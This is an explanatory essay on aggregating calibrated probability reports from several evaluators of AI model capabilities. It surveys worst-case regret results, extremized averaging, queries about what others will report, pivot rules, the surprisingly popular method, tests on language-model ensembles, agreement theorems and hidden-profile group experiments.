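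If the evaluators saw disjoint evidence, the combined estimate of 68.4% is off by 26 points, an extra squared error of 0.069. This is well above the guaranteed maximum of 0.0260, which applies to the average over everything the evaluators might have reported. With a prior of 20% and conditionally independent evidence, calibrated evaluators can report 60% and 75% together at most 21% of the time, so this miss adds at most 0.015 to the expected error. An aggregator who has received these two reports still faces the full 0.069.

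### Evidence that means nothing until it is combined

Both kinds of evidence considered so far rule out cases like the two private coin tosses, where each person's evidence is useless alone but the two together settle the question.

Something like this could happen in an AI evaluation. Suppose a model needs a particular one of two software tools to complete a task. An outside tester discovers which tool the model needs, and the developer knows which one the released version will include. If all four combinations of needed and included tool are equally likely, both correctly put the chance that the released version can do the task at 50%. They could find out whether it can by sharing what they know, but sharing only their probabilities would leave them both at 50%.

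If the opponent can choose situations like this, no rule has a regret below 0.25. The aggregator can get the same guarantee by ignoring the evaluators and always answering 50%.

Measuring regret against the best answer from the reports, instead of the full-evidence answer, doesn't help. To show this, Arieli and colleagues alter the set-up so that each evaluator reports slightly above or slightly below 50%, depending on what she saw. In one version, the claim is true when both reports fall on the same side of 50%, and in the other, when they fall on opposite sides. Someone who knew which version applied could always get the right answer from the reports, but an aggregator who didn't know could do almost no better than 50%.

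Chen and colleagues examine whether it helps an aggregator to know how often each evaluator reports each probability, which it could learn from her past reports alone. With this knowledge, regret falls to zero for nested evidence, because the better-informed evaluator's reports are more spread out and the aggregator can follow her. Regret also falls to zero for conditionally independent evidence about a true-or-false claim, because a calibrated evaluator's reports average to the prior.

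For unrestricted evidence, regret stays at 0.25. In the example with the two tools, each evaluator always reports 50%, so an aggregator couldn't learn how their findings fit together even from a perfect record of their reports. The spreads also don't show which kind of evidence the evaluators have. An aggregator who wrongly assumed the evidence was nested, and followed the evaluator with the wider spread, would ignore everything the other knew.

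### Why a bigger panel may not help

Arieli and colleagues prove that in the worst case the aggregator does worse with more evaluators, even if the evaluators are equally well informed and their evidence is conditionally independent. As the panel grows, the lowest possible worst-case regret approaches 0.25.

An example shows why. Suppose every evaluator reports either 25% or 75%, and in a very large panel three-quarters of them report 75%. If the prior was 50%, the claim must be true, because only a quarter would report 75% if it were false. But if the prior was 70%, the claim must be false, because about 96% would report 75% if it were true. Someone who knew the prior would be almost certain of the answer, while an aggregator who didn't could have no idea. (Asking the evaluators what they expected the others to report would also help.)

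In this example, some other patterns of reports would still reveal the truth. The proof removes most of them by adding more possible priors, which each make another pattern ambiguous, and by moving the individual reports closer to 50%.

The result is less alarming for a real panel than it sounds. For n evaluators, the theorem puts the regret of any rule at no less than:

1/4 − 3 × √(ln n ÷ n)

This is 0.16 for 10,000 evaluators and roughly zero for 1,000. For smaller panels it is negative, so it rules nothing out. Five evaluators of an AI model might do better or worse than two. The theorem's main lesson for them is that knowing the prior becomes more valuable as the panel grows, because a larger panel has more evidence that only someone who knows the prior can interpret.

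### Evidence with diminishing returns

Overlapping evidence is not nested and generally not conditionally independent, so the low regrets above don't apply to it. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, consider a broader class that can include it. They assume that the evaluators' evidence is substitutable, which roughly means that each new piece improves accuracy less when we already know more. In the extreme case, a test report that two evaluators have both read adds nothing the second time. The two coins are the opposite case, because all the improvement in accuracy comes from the second coin.

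The simplest version of this condition is too weak. Suppose half the time both evaluators know the answer, and the other half they are in the position of the two coin-tossers. On average, each evaluator's evidence contributes half of the possible accuracy, so the returns never increase. But in half the cases, the reports don't help the aggregator. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore also require that when everyone learns one evaluator's evidence, no group of evaluators gets worse at predicting what any other group believes.

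They measure success by the share of the possible improvement over the prior that a rule achieves. An aggregator who simply reports the prior scores 0%, and the full-evidence answer scores 100%. When the aggregator knows the prior, they recommend moving the average away from it:

combined probability = prior + factor × (average − prior)

| Evaluators | One chosen at random | Average | Limit for any rule without the prior | Extremized average | Factor |
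|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 56% | 60% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 25% | 41% | 44% | 49% | 1.48 |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 41% | 1.53 |

The table's figures for averaging and extremized averaging are guaranteed minimums, and results are often better. When two forecasters watch different flips of a coin that may be two-headed, averaging their forecasts achieves 74% of the possible improvement. Extremizing the average by 1.29, and replacing any negative probability with zero, achieves 83%.

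No rule can guarantee much more than the plain average does without using the prior, and even this simple correction, which uses it, guarantees more than any rule that doesn't. For A and B, the correction gives 20% + 1.29 × 47.5%, or about 81%. That is too high if their evidence is nested and too low if it is overlapping or disjoint, but it is slightly closer than 68.4% in the nested case and much closer in the other two.

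The factor never exceeds √3, or about 1.73, however many evaluators there are. With ten evaluators, the right factor would be ten if each knew a separate part of a total and one if they all had the same evidence, so a fixed factor has to work tolerably in both cases. Neyman and Roughgarden note that their factor is in line with what Satopää and Ungar found in real forecasts.

For two evaluators, the guarantee of 76% would provably be no higher even if the aggregator knew exactly how often each pair of reports occurs. So past reports, which some methods use to estimate overlap, can improve the answer only if the aggregator also assumes something about how the pieces of evidence combine, as the Gaussian model does.

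Substitutability may be a poor assumption for capabilities that are unlikely to begin with. Suppose the prior is 1%, and two conditionally independent tests are always positive if the model has the capability and positive 10% of the time if it doesn't. One positive test raises the probability to about 9%, and two raise it to about 50%. The second test reduces expected squared error five times as much as the first, so the returns increase. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a medical example in which one set of tests can include both substitutes and complements. Two tests might tend to produce false positives together, while another pair might complement each other by detecting different forms of a disease.

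### When only the connection is unknown

A and B's aggregator knows more than the one in Arieli and colleagues' model, because it knows the prior and is mainly unsure how the evidence is related. Chen and colleagues describe two papers by Levy and Razin on this problem. In the 2022 paper, Levy and Razin assume that the aggregator understands each source on its own but is unsure how the sources are correlated, and they look for predictions that are robust to that uncertainty. In the 2021 paper, they start from a known prior, find the arrangement of evidence most likely to have produced the reports, and use it to combine the reports.

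A robust answer is more useful when the aggregator is willing to rule out more possibilities. If the right answer for A and B must lie between 75% and 95%, an answer of 85% is off by at most about 10 points. But if the evidence can interact in any way, reports of 60% and 75% are compatible with any answer from 0% to 100%, and the safest choice is again 50%.

Knowing more about what the evaluators can distinguish may remove the uncertainty altogether. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) assumes that the aggregator knows how common each kind of case is and what each expert reports for it, but not how likely the claim is to be true in each kind. The paper constructs a new expert who is calibrated whatever those likelihoods are, rather than combining two numbers.

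Their example, recast here for AI models, has three equally common kinds of model. One evaluator can't tell the first two kinds apart and reports 30% for both, and 70% for the third. The other reports 10% for the first kind and can't tell the second and third apart, reporting 60% for both. Since the evaluators are calibrated, the probability for the first kind must be 10%. The first two kinds average 30%, so the second must be 50%, and the third is 70%. A model of the second kind therefore gets reports of 30% and 60%, and the right answer is exactly 50%. No worst-case allowance is necessary, because the evaluators' calibration determines the answer.

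The equations don't always determine every probability. The new expert may then have to treat several kinds of case alike, or choose at random between reports for the same kind of case. Tang and Zhang give an efficient algorithm for finding a new expert that can't be improved further, if random choices are allowed. They prove that without random choices, even deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists. The problem is NP-hard even with two experts, one of whom always reports the overall rate.

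The method suits a hospital with years of records, the example Tang and Zhang give. It would be harder to apply to AI models, because it requires knowing how each evaluator would have judged many other models and how common each kind of model is.

### Are worst cases a fair guide to real panels?

The case for worst-case rules is strongest when an aggregator first works with a group of evaluators. Arieli and colleagues point out that even people who will consult the same experts repeatedly start with no earlier experience with them to learn from. New AI models often put aggregators in this position, because the evaluators, their access and their tests may all change.

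But the worst cases can be far from anything a real panel faces. Averaging has a worst-case regret of 0.0625 because one evaluator might know nothing while the other knows the truth. That is unlikely when two teams have both spent weeks testing a model. On the other hand, a guarantee that assumes nested or conditionally independent evidence may not hold for a real panel at all. When METR assesses a developer's models using its own tests and the developer's private data, the evidence fits neither assumption.

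The assumption that the aggregator knows nothing about the prior also matters more than the choice between sophisticated rules. The table shows the answers for A and B. The last formula is a version of Chen and colleagues' rule that uses the prior, which they designed for evidence about an unknown probability.

| Rule | Uses the 20% prior | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No | 67.5% |
| Precision or average-prior rule | No | 68.4% |
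| Chen and colleagues, true-or-false claim | No | 68.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, hidden chance | No | 70.7% |
| Neyman and Roughgarden | Yes | 81% |
| Chen and colleagues, hidden chance | Yes | 84% |

Years of work on rules without a prior changed the answer by at most three points, while adding the prior changed it by more than ten. The prior doesn't have to be exact. With a prior of 10% or 30% instead of 20%, Neyman and Roughgarden's correction would give 84% or 78%. An aggregator with even a rough idea of how common a capability is among similar models should use that as the prior.

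Low regret also doesn't make a rule cautious. Squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, but missing a dangerous capability may do far more harm than a false alarm. If two evaluators report 20% and 40%, the precision rule gives 28%, which is lower than their average. Since the rule doesn't provide a safety margin, someone who wants one should lower the probability at which they take precautions.

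These guarantees assume calibrated evaluators, which is their main practical weakness. The precision rule adopts any report of 0% or 100% as the combined answer, which is right if the evaluator is never wrong when certain. If B mistakenly reported 0% because a broken test harness had stopped the model from running, the combined answer would be 0% whatever A had found. Even a mistaken 1% from B would pull A's 60% down to about 11%, whereas a plain average would be about 30%. Chen and colleagues cite recent work on experts who neglect base rates or deliberately mislead, but a guarantee against one kind of error may not protect against another.

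## Asking evaluators what others will say

Under the rules so far, the aggregator asks each evaluator only about the claim itself. The aggregator can learn more by also asking her what the others will report. To predict someone else's report, an evaluator has to think about which evidence the two of them share, and her answer can reveal how strong that evidence is.

In the earlier example of a model's score on a secret test, A reported 9 points above expectations and B reported 6, but both figures included the same 3 points from a published report. Counting those 3 points only once gives the full-evidence answer of 12.

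Now the aggregator asks A to predict B's report. A knows that B has read the published report, which adds 3 points. She also knows that B has private evidence, but she has no idea whether it is good or bad news, so her best guess of its effect is zero. She therefore predicts 3, which is the contribution of the shared evidence. The aggregator can then subtract this duplicate from the sum of the two reports to get 9 + 6 − 3 = 12.

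Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, give this example for any number of experts, n. Each expert sees one private signal and one common signal that everyone sees. The signals are independent, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the experts are estimating their sum. Each expert reports her private signal plus the common one. If any expert predicts any other expert's report, her answer equals the common signal, so:

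total = sum of all the reports − (n − 1) × that prediction

If experts are also asked what others will say, the combined estimate has no error, however many experts there are. Without that extra question, the best rule with n experts multiplies the sum of their reports by 2/(n + 1). It leaves 11% of the variance in the total unexplained with two experts, 44% with five and 67% with ten.

### One question for each evaluator

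Evidence can overlap in more complicated ways, as it did when evaluator C joined A and B. Here is a version of that panel with effects that add up:

| Evidence | Effect on estimate | Seen by |
|---|---|---|
| Published test report | +3 | A, B and C |
| Internal test result | +2 | B and C |
| A's tests | +6 | A |
| B's other internal results | +3 | B |
| C's own tests | −1 | C |

The total is 13. If asked for plain estimates, A would say 9, B would say 8 and C would say 4. The aggregator instead asks A for an estimate, asks B how far the total will exceed A's answer, and asks C how far the total will exceed the sum of A's and B's answers. None of them hears the others' answers.

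A says 9. B's own estimate is 8 and she expects A to say 3, so she answers 8 − 3 = 5. C's own estimate is 4. He expects A to say 3, and he expects B to say 2, because B will already have left out the published report and he can't guess the effect of her other results. So he answers 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. The three answers add up to 13.

Frongillo and colleagues prove that this method works for any pattern of overlap, provided the pieces of evidence are independent and their effects add up. Asking each evaluator one suitable question is enough to recover all the information. The method therefore needs one number per evaluator, whereas removing overlaps by dividing out shared probabilities could take seven numbers for three evaluators and 1,023 for ten.

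If the aggregator can ask only d questions of n experts, the best guaranteed error (the share of variance left unexplained) is 1 − d/n. With a panel of five, two questions leave up to 60% of the variance unexplained, and each further question lowers that maximum by 20 percentage points. The worst case is when all the evidence is private, because the aggregator then misses everything known only to the experts it didn't ask.

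### What the evaluators have to know

In this model the experts have to know the prior and who has seen what, but the aggregator doesn't. C could answer correctly only because he knew that A had read the published report, that B had read it too, and that B would subtract it. In a panel of ten, the last person questioned has to work through a chain of such reasoning about the nine others.

An aggregator that asks evaluators more questions can rely on shorter chains of reasoning. The next table gives the worst-case share of variance left unexplained by the best linear rule, calculated from a formula in the same paper. In the middle column, the rule also uses predictions of other people's estimates, and in the last column it uses predictions of those predictions as well.

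| Evaluators | Estimates only | With predictions | With predictions of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 44% | 8% | 1% |

Most of the benefit comes from the simplest kind of prediction. But with five evaluators, even that requires five estimates and a prediction for each of the ten pairs, or 15 answers in total.

Experts also need a reason to answer carefully. Frongillo and colleagues propose paying each expert according to how close her answer comes to what it was meant to predict, and they show that honest answers are then the only equilibrium. The aggregator can score a prediction of B's report as soon as B reports, but it can score B's report itself only against the truth, which may never be known for a dangerous capability.

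The method also depends on the evidence being additive. In the earlier example, one evaluator knew which software tool a model needed and another knew which tool the released version would include. Each would correctly predict that the other would say 50%, so the aggregator would learn nothing. Frongillo and colleagues leave correlated signals to future work. They suggest focusing on evidence with diminishing returns, because no method can work for every possible pattern.

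### Why predicted probabilities lean towards the predictor

When evaluators report probabilities, a prediction of someone else's report differs slightly from the probability that the shared evidence supports. In the overlapping version of the running example, the published report alone supports 43%, A reports 60% and B reports 75%. Suppose B's private evidence comes from a test that is positive for 80% of models with the capability and 20% of models without it. B will report 75% if the test is positive and about 16% if it is negative.

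A doesn't know the result, but her evidence makes the capability more likely, so it also makes a positive result more likely. She puts the chance of a positive result at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. She expects B to report 49% on average, which lies between the shared probability of 43% and her own 60%. An aggregator who mistook 49% for the shared probability and divided by its odds would get 82% instead of the correct 86%.

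This error is fairly small, but its direction is predictable. People with private evidence expect others to have found something similar, so their predictions understate how much of their evidence is private. Practical rules have to allow for this.

### Pivoting away from the predictions

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, describes several such rules, beginning with one that Palley and Soll introduced in 2019. Each member of a crowd estimates a quantity and predicts the average estimate of the others. The aggregator then calculates:

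minimal pivot = 2 × average report − average prediction

The minimal pivot takes the average report and adds the amount by which it exceeds the average prediction of what others will report, or subtracts the shortfall if it is lower. If a crowd's average report is 52 and its average prediction is 50.5, the minimal pivot is 53.5.

The underlying model divides a large crowd into laypeople, who have only the shared evidence, and mavens, who each also have a private sample. Laypeople report the shared estimate and predict that others will do the same. Mavens combine the shared estimate with their private samples, and the errors in those samples cancel across the crowd. If k is the proportion of mavens multiplied by the weight each gives to private evidence, the average report covers a fraction k of the distance from the shared estimate to the truth, and the average prediction covers only k².

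Suppose the shared evidence points to 50, the truth is 58, half the crowd are mavens, and mavens give half their weight to private evidence. Then k is 1/4, so the average report is 50 + 8/4 = 52 and the average prediction is 50 + 8/16 = 50.5. The aggregator can reach the truth by starting at the average report and moving away from the average prediction by 1/k times the gap between them, which gives 52 + 4 × 1.5 = 58.

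The aggregator usually doesn't know k. The minimal pivot uses a multiple of 1, which is the smallest that the model allows. Rilling proposes a multiple of 2:

neutral pivot = 3 × average report − 2 × average prediction

In the example, this gives 55. In a large crowd, 2 is the largest multiple that never gives a higher expected squared error than the average report, whatever the value of k. This is because a multiple of m multiplies the error of the average by 1 − mk. Since k can be anything from 0 to 1, this factor stays between −1 and 1 for every k only if m is no more than 2.

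The neutral pivot is more accurate than the minimal pivot if k is below 2/3. Rilling calculates that this happens 94% of the time if the proportion of mavens and the weight of their private evidence are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For AI evaluations, 94% may be too high, because every panel member might have extensive tests of their own.

### Knowledge-weighted estimates

Palley and Satopää's knowledge-weighted estimate (2023) gives each person a separate weight:

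combined estimate = sum of (each person's weight × that person's report)

The aggregator chooses the weights so that, if nobody made random mistakes, the result would be the full-evidence answer. In the laypeople-and-mavens model, each person's prediction lies k times as far from the shared estimate as their own report does, and the average report lies k times as far from the shared estimate as the truth does. So weights that make the weighted average of the predictions equal the actual average report also make the weighted average of the reports equal the truth. The aggregator can find these weights without knowing k. In the example, weights that bring the predictions to 52 bring the reports to 58.

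Individual weights can account for differences in skill, which a pivot ignores, but they are harder to estimate when people make mistakes in their reports or predictions.

### How much the corrections helped

Rilling compared these methods on twelve existing datasets. The table shows how much each method reduced root-mean-square error relative to a plain average.

| Task | People | Questions | Minimal pivot | Knowledge-weighted | Neutral pivot |
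|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 68–107 | 36 | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| Grocery prices | 49 | 10 | 7% | 8% | 13% |
| Biased coins, everyone has private flips | 46–125 | 72 | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Biased coins, some have private flips | 46–125 | 24 | 16% | 21% | 27% |
| Biased coins, some share the same extra flips | 46–125 | 24 | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| College basketball, round of 16 | 48–165 | 24 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
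| College basketball, round of 64 | 48–165 | 96 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| General knowledge, five sets | 89–95 | 100 each | 4–14% | 6–18% | 8–25% |

In the coin experiments, people saw some flips of a biased coin and estimated its chance of landing heads. The experimenters controlled who saw which flips, so these are the clearest tests of whether the methods handle shared evidence. The corrections helped most when everyone had flips that no one else saw, and much less when the better-informed people had all seen the same extra flips. The second case is closer to that of several reviewers who have read the same internal report.

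The neutral pivot had the lowest error on eight datasets. On the other four, the best method was Peker's surprising overshoot (2023), which picks a report by its rank. If 30% of people predict a higher average than the actual one, it uses the report that is higher than 70% of the others.

With hindsight, the best multiple for pivoting ranged from 1.5 to 7.8 and was above 2 in nine of the twelve datasets, so even the neutral pivot was usually too cautious. This may be because people rely mostly on shared evidence. They may also assume others think as they do, which would make the gap between their reports and predictions too small. An aggregator can't safely use a much larger multiple without knowing which crowds need one.

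### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec and colleagues (2017) designed a similar method for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each one. The aggregator picks the answer with the largest value of:

actual share − average predicted share

This method can resolve the earlier example of a very large panel in which three-quarters of the evaluators report 75% and the rest report 25%. The right answer depends on the prior. Different priors can produce these same reports, but they lead the evaluators to make different predictions about what others will say.

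| Prior | Actual share reporting 75% | Average predicted share | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 56% | True |
| 70% | 75% | 88% | False |

With a prior of 70%, evaluators expect almost everyone to report 75%, because most would do so even if the claim were false. If only three-quarters do, the higher report is less common than expected, which is evidence against the claim. The aggregator doesn't need to know the prior, because the evaluators' predictions already reflect it.

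As Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Majority Voting*, Prelec and colleagues showed that the method always finds the right answer if there are infinitely many equally well-informed people who share a common prior and whose private evidence is conditionally independent. In many studies of people, the method has correctly overruled the majority.

### Tests on language models

Ai and colleagues adapted the method for language models. They estimated the models' predictions of one another instead of asking for them. For each answer one model gave, they counted how often another model gave each possible answer, over many questions. This doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

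The surprisingly popular answer was right less often than a majority vote (80% of the time, compared with 85%) in a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on questions with two options.

This method can choose the wrong answer even when half the models are always right. In a group of four, say two models are always right and two guess at random. When both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied at two each. Because the two good models always agree, the method predicts about 2.3 votes for the right answer and 1.7 for the wrong one. The wrong answer wins because it got more votes than predicted, although the guessers agreed only by chance.

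Ai and colleagues therefore tried an inverse rule, which compares the votes with what each model's opposite answer would have predicted. It was right 90% of the time in the simulation. They also estimated each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and weighted its vote by the log-odds of that accuracy. On two-option questions, a model that is right 90% of the time gets 5.4 times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time.

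They tested both methods on four models, including GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Majority | Inverse rule | Estimated accuracy weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, which of two AI answers was rated higher | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU, a four-option exam | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Which women will leave a phone-based maternal health programme | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

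The gains over a majority vote are about one percentage point or less in most cases. Ai and colleagues think the original method has little to correct because capable models have weaker shared biases than human crowds. But on a harder set of exam questions, where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer, the majority was right only 17% of the time, and weighting the models by accuracy gave the right answer 25% of the time. Models that make the same mistakes also agree often, which could make them look more accurate than they are.

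A study of essay marking found strong shared biases in newer models. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They used 153 to choose prompts and set weights, and compared the models' marks for the other 608 with human markers' marks.

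| Method | Average error, in marks | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7.4 | 0.49 |
| Gemini | 7.2 | 0.42 |
| GPT | 7.2 | 0.44 |
| Mean of the three | 7.1 | 0.47 |
| Median | 7.1 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy-weighted mean | 7.1 | 0.47 |
| "Surprisingly popular" variant | 7.2 | 0.43 |

Combining the marks hardly helped, and weighting them by accuracy did no better than a plain mean. The last row is weak evidence about Prelec's method, which needs a large panel. Corsi and colleagues had only three models, so they instead averaged the probabilities that each model gave to the possible marks and chose the mark with the highest average, without comparing actual answers with predicted ones.

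The three models made similar errors. On 63% of assignments, all three marks were too high or all three were too low, compared with the 19% that independent errors would produce. The models marked the weakest work about 12 points too high and the best work about 12 points too low. They agreed most at the university where they were least accurate.

Asking these models to predict one another's marks might not have helped. If each correctly predicts that the others will give marks like its own, the average prediction equals the average report. A pivot then leaves the average report and its error unchanged. Predictions can reveal evidence that only some evaluators have, but not a mistake that all of them make.

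### When the other side's evidence is confidential

An outside tester often doesn't know what a developer's internal results contain. In the additive example, this is not a problem by itself, because A expects B's private evidence to have no effect on average, however much there is. But A needs to know which parts of her own evidence B has also seen. The next table shows how A's beliefs about this change the answer when A reports 9 and B reports 6.

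| A's belief about B | A's prediction | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Has read the published report (correct) | 3 | 12 |
| Has a 50% chance of having read it | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Has seen none of A's evidence | 0 | 15 |
| Has found everything A found | 9 | 6 |

An outside tester would make the last mistake if she assumed that the developer already knew about every weakness she had found. Her findings would then not affect the combined estimate. An evidence register could prevent this by showing her which items B had used.

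For probabilities, the amount of confidential evidence matters too. If A thinks B has nothing beyond the published report, she should predict 43%. If she thinks B's internal results settle the question, she should predict her own probability, 60%, because B will report close to 100% if the claim is true and close to 0% otherwise. If the aggregator treats these predictions as the shared probability, it gets combined answers of 86% and 75%. They differ because A's predictions reflect her guess about B's access as well as the evidence they share.

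Predictions give evaluators another way to influence the result. With two evaluators, if the developer predicts a figure 10 points higher than it expects from the outside tester, the minimal pivot falls by 5 points and the neutral pivot by 10. A developer that wanted its model to look safe could lower the result this way without changing its own report.

### Panels of two or three

The multiples of 1 and 2 come from a theory of large crowds. For small panels, the right multiple depends on the number of evaluators and on how their evidence combines. The table compares two simple cases in which everyone has the same shared evidence and one private piece. In the middle column, the pieces are equally precise measurements of one quantity, and the evaluators have almost no prior knowledge of it. In the last column, the effects of the pieces add up, as in the example from Frongillo and colleagues.

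| Evaluators | Right multiple for repeated measurements | Right multiple for additive effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Very many | 2 | No limit |

For a panel of three, the minimal pivot is therefore exactly right in one case and the neutral pivot in the other. To choose between them, an aggregator has to decide whether the evaluators measured the same thing repeatedly or found separate things, and real evaluations usually involve some of each.

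A single mistake also has more influence in a small panel. If one of three evaluators reports a figure 15 points too high, the plain average rises by 5 points, the minimal pivot by 10 and the neutral pivot by 15. Rilling found that the neutral pivot did poorly in groups of about five drawn at random from the larger crowds, and improved quickly as the groups grew.

In the running example, A expects B to report 49%, and B, making a similar assumption about A's tests, expects A to report 46%. The average report is 67.5% and the average prediction is about 47.7%. The minimal pivot gives 87%, close to the correct 86%, but the neutral pivot overshoots to 107%, which the aggregator would have to cut to 100%.

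A different problem with the surprisingly popular answer is that it gives a verdict without a probability. Suppose the prior is 70%, two of three evaluators report 75% and the third reports 25%. The method's verdict is that the claim is false, as it was for the very large panel. That verdict was almost certainly right for the large panel, but with three conditionally independent evaluators there is still a 36% chance that the claim is true. Someone deciding whether to release a model would need to know how likely the verdict is to be wrong.

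With so few evaluators, it may be simpler to ask them what probability the published report would warrant on its own. A then doesn't have to guess what B knows, but they both have to identify which evidence they share. Predictions of each other's answers are more useful when the evaluators can't identify it, for example because much of it is general experience with similar models that neither would think to list.

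## Sharing the evidence itself

Evaluators who can talk to each other can share their evidence and then judge again, instead of guessing what the others know. If this worked perfectly, they would all have the same evidence and reach the same probability, and nobody would need a rule for combining their judgements. But they may be allowed to share only their probabilities, they may spend their discussion on what they all already knew, or the evaluator with the most evidence may choose which parts to show.

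### Exchanging probabilities until everyone agrees

Suppose A and B take turns announcing their probabilities, each taking account of what the other has said. In the disjoint version of the running example, A says 60%. B works out how strong A's evidence must be, combines it with her own and says 95%. A can do the same calculation, and they agree.

Sharing evidence also works when A's and B's evidence overlaps, if each knows that the other has read the published report. B then counts only the rest of A's evidence and says 86%. An outside aggregator who didn't know how strong the report was could get no closer than about 90%.

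Robert Aumann proved the basic result about such exchanges in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two rational people start from the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Kong and Schoenebeck explain the intuition in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) by noting that two rational people can't both keep believing they know more than the other.

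Later work showed that two people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their estimates. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the announcements stop changing after finitely many messages. Aaronson showed that the two estimates can come within ε of each other, except with probability δ, in a number of rounds that grows no faster than 1/(δε²), however much evidence the two people have. Each round in which they still disagree reveals at least a certain amount of information about the claim, and the total they can reveal is limited.

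But evaluators can agree without having combined their evidence. In the earlier example of two software tools, A knew which tool a model needed and B knew which one the released version would include. Suppose also that half of such models can't do the task with either tool, and that A has learned that this one can with the right tool. A says 50%. B first says 25%, but moves to 50% after hearing A's figure. They now agree and have no reason to change their minds, yet the full-evidence answer is either 0% or 100%. If A had told B which tool the model needed, B would have known which.

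Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this can't happen when the evaluators' evidence is conditionally independent. Once everyone nearly agrees, each evaluator's unrevealed evidence can be worth only a small amount on its own, say ε. With conditional independence, the unrevealed evidence of n evaluators is worth at most n × ε in total, so near-agreement means that they are also close to the full-evidence answer. The example with the tools doesn't meet this condition. (Kong and Schoenebeck measure worth in bits of information. Measured by squared error, conditionally independent evidence can have increasing returns, as it did in the earlier example with a 1% prior.)

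This result can still hold when both evaluators have seen some of the same evidence. If they both know that they share it, they can treat it as part of the prior, and only the remaining evidence has to be conditionally independent.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, prove a similar result for evidence with diminishing returns. The returns must diminish in every situation the conversation could narrow things down to, not just on average. They also point out that whether two experts agree depends on how agreement is measured. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10 billion, the squared difference is tiny, but most people would say they disagree strongly. The result also covers measures that treat this as a large disagreement.

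All these theorems assume honest people who apply Bayes' rule to each other's announcements. Kong and Schoenebeck contrast this with the DeGroot model, in which people move towards a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. A and B could agree on 67.5% this way, which is no better than averaging their reports. An aggregator who hears only that two evaluators discussed an AI model and agreed can't tell whether they used Bayes' rule or averaged their opinions.

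### Why groups discuss what everyone knows

Evaluators who meet should reach better judgements than those who only exchange numbers, because they can describe their evidence. Psychologists have tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the group's combined evidence favours the best option, but each member's share points to a worse one.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two candidates. The better candidate has six good points and three bad ones, and the worse candidate has three good points and six bad ones. All three judges know the better candidate's three bad points, but each knows only two of the six good ones. They also all know the worse candidate's three good points, but each knows only two of the six bad ones. Each judge therefore sees two good points and three bad for the better candidate, and three good points and two bad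 for the worse one. All three prefer the worse candidate, so any average of their opinions would favour that candidate too.

If the points all count equally, the judges can solve this puzzle without meeting by using the rule for additive evidence. Each judge gives the better candidate a score of −1, and the shared evidence alone gives −3. Adding the three scores and subtracting the two extra copies of the shared evidence gives −3 + 6 = +3, the correct total. If the judges don't know which evidence they share, they have to bring out the good points in discussion.

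Stasser and Titus ran the original experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Students in groups of four chose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four bad ones, and the remaining information either tilted all four members towards B or split them between B and C. Together, the members of each group still had all the information, and Stasser and Titus warned them that they might have read different things.

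| What members read | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial, tilted towards B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial, split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion made the partly informed groups slightly worse. The split groups did no better than the others, although Stasser and Titus had expected them to argue more and so uncover A's merits. Only seven of the partly informed groups chose A, and each of those happened to include at least two members who already preferred A. After the discussion, members of the partly informed groups remembered more good points about the winner, but most of these were points that every member had read beforehand.

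One reason is that an item known to more people has more chances to come up. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any item they know, an item that all four know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for an item that only one knows. Members also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, and in a hidden profile that option is the wrong one. There may also be a social reason, since people seem to rate colleagues as more capable for mentioning things that everyone already knows.

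Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, found that discussion may have little effect on a group's judgement. Members of three-person groups predicted students' grades, first individually and then together. Information that all three members had seen influenced the group's answer more than information that only one had seen, though the members didn't notice this. The difference disappeared once Gigone and Hastie accounted for the members' earlier judgements, because shared information had already shaped all three of the opinions that the group combined. Like an average, the group's answer had the weakness of giving more weight to information that more members had seen. The groups were also no more accurate than the average of their members' judgements.

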